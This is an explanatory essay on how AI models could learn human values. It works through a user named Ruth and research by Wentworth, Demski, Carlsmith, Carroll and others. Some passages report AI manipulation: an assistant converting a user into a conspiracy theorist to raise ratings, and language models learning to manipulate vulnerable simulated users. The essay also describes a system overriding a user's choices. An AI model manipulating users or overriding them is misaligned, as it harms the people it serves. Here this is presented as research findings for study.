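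*The Econ within or the Econ above* defends preference purification by distinguishing procedural rationality (how people reason) from structural rationality (whether their attitudes fit together). An account based on structural rationality doesn't need an inner agent. That is a fair answer to the charge of bad psychology, but Ruth could make her messages consistent by always being firm or by always being gentle, and coherence doesn't favour either. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *On the Econ within*, also acknowledge that Daniel Hausman, the philosopher whose defence of purification they had criticised, doesn't fully endorse the approach.

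The economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel suggest a more modest rule. A planner first discards choices people made when they couldn't pay attention or process information properly. The planner then respects a preference between two things only if it stays the same when irrelevant circumstances change, and otherwise accepts that the answer is ambiguous.

### Wanting things that may not exist

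Ruth's values would be hard to learn even if she were perfectly consistent. She wants her brother to respect her, not just to sound respectful on the phone. She can't observe his respect directly, so it is a latent variable in her picture of the world. In *The Pointers Problem*, the AI researcher John Wentworth argues that most human values concern things people know only through such a picture, and that some of those things may not exist. For example, someone might want ghosts to be happy, not just want to believe that they are. The problem is to work out what in the world, if anything, each part of a person's picture refers to.

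If the assistant uses Ruth's model of the world, it inherits her mistakes, but a more accurate model may not include something she cares about. Suppose she wants her late father to be pleased that his children are speaking to each other. An assistant whose model has no afterlife could drop this goal or treat it as a wish to do what he would have wanted, and nothing in the model determines which is right.

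Asking people to rank outcomes doesn't avoid the problem. Wentworth imagines an AI that shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. One world contains a genocide that hardly appears in the pictures. The person might rank a world low only if mass graves appear in its news, and the AI might then learn that people prefer genocides to go unreported. People's choices also can't show how much they care about strangers whose lives they will never affect.

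Abram Demski, another AI researcher, replied in the comments on *The Pointers Problem* that nobody should impose a translation between the two pictures from outside. People often discover that something they valued isn't real, and they have ways of dealing with it. Demski wants the AI to learn which of these ways people endorse, and to rely on the beliefs they would endorse on reflection.

Demski develops this idea in *Learning Normativity* (2020). People learn to use a language correctly without a final authority, since teachers, dictionaries and even most speakers can be wrong. Demski proposes that machines learn norms in a similar way, treating all feedback as fallible, including feedback on how to interpret other feedback. Ruth's regret might correct her thumbs-up, and her later remark that she regrets everything in winter might correct the regret. This fits constructivism, because people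 can make a standard and still be wrong about it at any stage. But the assistant eventually has to send a message, and if no feedback is final, the message it sends may depend on when it stops revising.

### Values as a pattern in rewards

In *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter*, Wentworth and David Lorell try to explain what people's beliefs about their own values refer to. They suggest that the brain treats its reward signals, such as pleasure or disgust, as evidence about values. A person's values are real to the extent that one consistent set of values compactly describes those signals. Harry Potter is real in a similar sense. No such boy exists, but readers can learn about him and be wrong about him, and the books would be hard to summarise without him.

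This view is realist in one respect, because Ruth's values don't depend on what she believes about them. It also makes the empirical claim that people's reward signals compress well. Wentworth and Lorell admit that this might be false, in which case a sceptic about values would be right.

But Harry Potter is also incomplete. He has a scar, but there is no fact about how many hairs he has, because nothing in the books determines it. Ruth's rewards might likewise show that she values both the money and the phone calls without determining how much she values each. The account also assumes that a reward is evidence for valuing something, not against it. That assumption rules out the anti-rational Ruth, and it is normative in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense, though very plausible.

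Wentworth and Lorell use compression to distinguish a change in values from a change in beliefs about them. Having a child can alter someone's reward signals for years, so one set of values for before and another for after may describe the signals better than a single set. But someone who thinks they value power may feel unexpectedly squeamish about stepping on people to get it. If they would have felt that way all along, only their beliefs about their values have changed.

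Suppose it takes 50 bits to describe a set of values, plus 5 bits for each reward signal the set gets wrong. Ruth enjoyed nights out before she had children and now prefers evenings at home. One set of values gets 30 signals wrong and takes 200 bits. Two sets get only 4 wrong and take 130 bits, including 10 to record when the change happened, so by this test her values changed. If one set had got only 8 signals wrong, it would have taken 90 bits, and by the same test her values would have stayed the same.

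However, someone could describe Ruth as always having valued nights out while childless and evenings at home while a parent. If this longer description takes 70 bits and gets 4 signals wrong, its total is 90 bits, and her values never changed. One commenter raised a similar problem with rats that find salt unpleasant until they are starved of it. Either their values change or they always valued a healthy balance of salt. The reply was that the more compact description is correct. But the length of a description depends on the language used, so in close cases the choice of language could decide whether Ruth's values changed.

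Another commenter asked about influences that people aren't sure they endorse. A child might learn to enjoy dutiful work because of hard-working friends, or an adult might move to a new community and gradually adopt its politics. If the reward signals have changed permanently, compression can identify a change in values, but it can't show whether the change was legitimate.

Drugs raise a related difficulty. Wentworth and Lorell compare a drug rush to a television screen going half blue, which viewers take for a fault in the set and not part of the programme. A commenter replied that some people say they love the drug. Whether they see the craving as their own or as an intrusion depends partly on how they feel about wanting it. So whether they judge a signal faulty may already depend on what they value.

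A third objection is about someone who loses all reward signals but can program new ones. That person would presumably use their existing values to choose the new signals, so the signals can't be the only source of the values. The paper compares this to restoring a wiped database from a temporary copy, where the database is still the normal source of the information. The comparison seems right for a rare accident, but it would be less convincing if people or machines could routinely change what someone finds rewarding.

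### Values that the assistant can change

An assistant that talks to Ruth every day may change her values while trying to learn them. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models this by giving a person a different reward function for each state of mind they could reach. In its main example, an AI can show conspiracy theories to Bob. He rates being shown them at −100 at first, but they turn him into a conspiracy theorist who rates it at 100. An AI that adds up Bob's ratings as he makes them gets −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 over three steps, so it learns to convert him.

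Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives for such a system, and each either permits questionable influence or makes the system too cautious. If only Bob's final judgement counts, the AI has even more reason to convert him. They think standard RLHF resembles this objective, because people judge an answer after it may already have persuaded them. If only Bob's initial judgement counts, an AI that meets him after he has become a conspiracy theorist will try to keep him one.

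Using initial judgements can also push people away from the values they started with. In another example, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. An AI that serves his original ambition would make him a poet and keep him miserable. Looking only one step ahead doesn't solve the problem, since clickbait gets clicks immediately but loses the user's trust later.

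The safest of the eight objectives lets the AI act only if every reward function the person could come to have rates the result at least as highly as inaction. In Bob's case, only inaction meets this condition. The numbers in his example don't determine which changes are legitimate. Carroll and colleagues point out that the influence could look welcome in a different story with the same numbers, such as one where the AI teaches a bored pupil to love music.

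There is some evidence that this is a practical problem. Later in 2024, Marcus Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained language models on feedback from simulated users. The models learned to manipulate the few users who were easy to manipulate and behaved normally with the others.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that if Ruth acts on her values imperfectly, a system that has learned those values correctly and maximises them can still do better by overriding her decisions. A system that did so would be treating its model of Ruth as the inner rational agent and Ruth herself as the shell.

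One of the eight objectives treats a single reward function as correct, perhaps the values Ruth would have if she knew more and thought for longer. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *On the Limits of Idealized Values* (2021), doubts that idealising a person's values like this always gives one answer. Ruth might spend a year talking to mediators or a year reading moral philosophy, and might end up with different values. To choose between these processes, she would need a further standard, which she could also idealise in different ways. A realist can hope that all the sensible processes lead to the same values. Carlsmith thinks people may at some point have to decide what to value rather than discover it.

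### Norms in place of preferences

Tan Zhi-Xuan and three colleagues argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) that preferences are the wrong target because they leave out much of what people mean by their values, and because some values may not be comparable on a single scale. They propose aligning each AI system with norms that suit its social role and that the people it affects could agree on. For example, a good adviser wouldn't invent a court deadline or make Ruth angrier to keep her talking, however much she cares about the money.

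Leibo and colleagues similarly argue that societies work without shared goals because people have ways of resolving conflicts, including a shared sense of what is appropriate. They worry that aligning AI with a supposed common goal could let one group impose its values on others. They acknowledge that norms can stabilise bad behaviour.

Norms narrow the problem and protect people like Ruth's brother, whom a model of Ruth's preferences might leave out. But the firm and gentle drafts could both be appropriate, so the assistant would still need a way to choose between them.

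### Acting without a definite answer

If Ruth has no exact exchange rate between money and peace, the assistant can keep a set of admissible value functions, which are all those that fit what is settled about her. Suppose the weights on money and peace add up to 1, all she has said and done rules out a weight on money below 0.4 or above 0.7, and nothing favours any particular weight in between.

| Option | Money | Peace | Total if money's weight is 0.4 | Total if it is 0.7 |
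|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm draft | 8 | 2 | 4.4 | 6.2 |
| Gentle draft | 4 | 7 | 5.8 | 4.9 |
| Insulting draft with the wrong deadline | 3 | 1 | 1.8 | 2.4 |
| Send nothing | 2 | 5 | 3.8 | 2.9 |

Each option's total is linear in the weight, so an option that beats another at both ends of the range also beats it throughout the range. The firm and gentle drafts both beat sending nothing, which beats the insulting draft, and the assistant can act on those comparisons. But the firm draft beats the gentle one only if the money's weight is above 5/9, so the assistant should show Ruth both and let her choose.

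The assistant can also look for a better option. A draft that names the sum and a date but offers to talk first might score 7 for both money and peace. Its total would be 7 at every weight, and both other drafts would total less than that throughout the range, so the assistant could recommend it without knowing the exact weight.

An assistant that averages would treat the range as uncertainty about one true weight. If it considers every weight from 0.4 to 0.7 equally likely, the average is 0.55 and the gentle draft beats the firm one, 5.35 to 5.30. If slightly different starting assumptions made the average 0.56, the firm draft would win, 5.36 to 5.32, and Ruth's brother would receive a different message.

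Averaging is reasonable if Ruth has a true weight. Suppose it is equally likely to be 0.4 or 0.7. Without asking, the assistant does best by sending the gentle draft, which has an expected total of 5.35. If Ruth can report her weight accurately, asking raises the expected total to 6.0. But if she has no exact weight to report, her answer is a decision, and the assistant should ask because that decision is hers.

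This changes how long the assistant should keep asking. In an assistance game, the machine has less reason to ask as it becomes more certain about the person's reward function. But if part of the target is indeterminate, the assistant should leave that part to Ruth even after a thousand conversations, and treat her choice as settling only this message.

Holding back can be less cautious than acting. If the court deadline is tonight and the assistant can't reach Ruth, sending nothing is worse than sending either draft at every admissible weight. The assistant may then send either one if Ruth has authorised it to act for her.

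An assistant that leaves some comparisons open can end up worse off through a series of permissible choices. Suppose it starts with a polished firm draft that scores 8 and 3, replaces it with the gentle draft, and then replaces that with the ordinary firm draft. Each swap is an improvement under some admissible weights and a loss under others, so both seem permissible, but the polished draft beats the ordinary one under every admissible weight. To avoid this, the assistant can record the options it has given up and refuse any option that is worse than one of them under every admissible weight.

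The limits of the range are also more exact than they should be. If Ruth's values are vague in the way baldness is, no exact weight separates the admissible weights from the inadmissible ones. The developer can check whether moving the limits changes the recommendation. The draft that scores 7 and 7 beats the firm draft until the weight on money reaches 5/6, so it doesn't matter whether the upper limit is 0.7 or 0.75. A very wide range would make the assistant ask about everything, while a very narrow one would impose a decision that Ruth never made.

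A realist would expect the range to shrink as evidence about Ruth accumulates. An operationalist would report a separate weight for each way of asking her, such as 0.45 from dividing points and 0.65 from past choices, without claiming that either is closer to the truth. A constructivist would expect part of the range to remain until Ruth decides. If her answers converge on one weight over several months, the assistant can reasonably use it. If they stay spread between 0.5 and 0.6, the choice between the firm and gentle drafts is still Ruth's, and she may choose differently next time.
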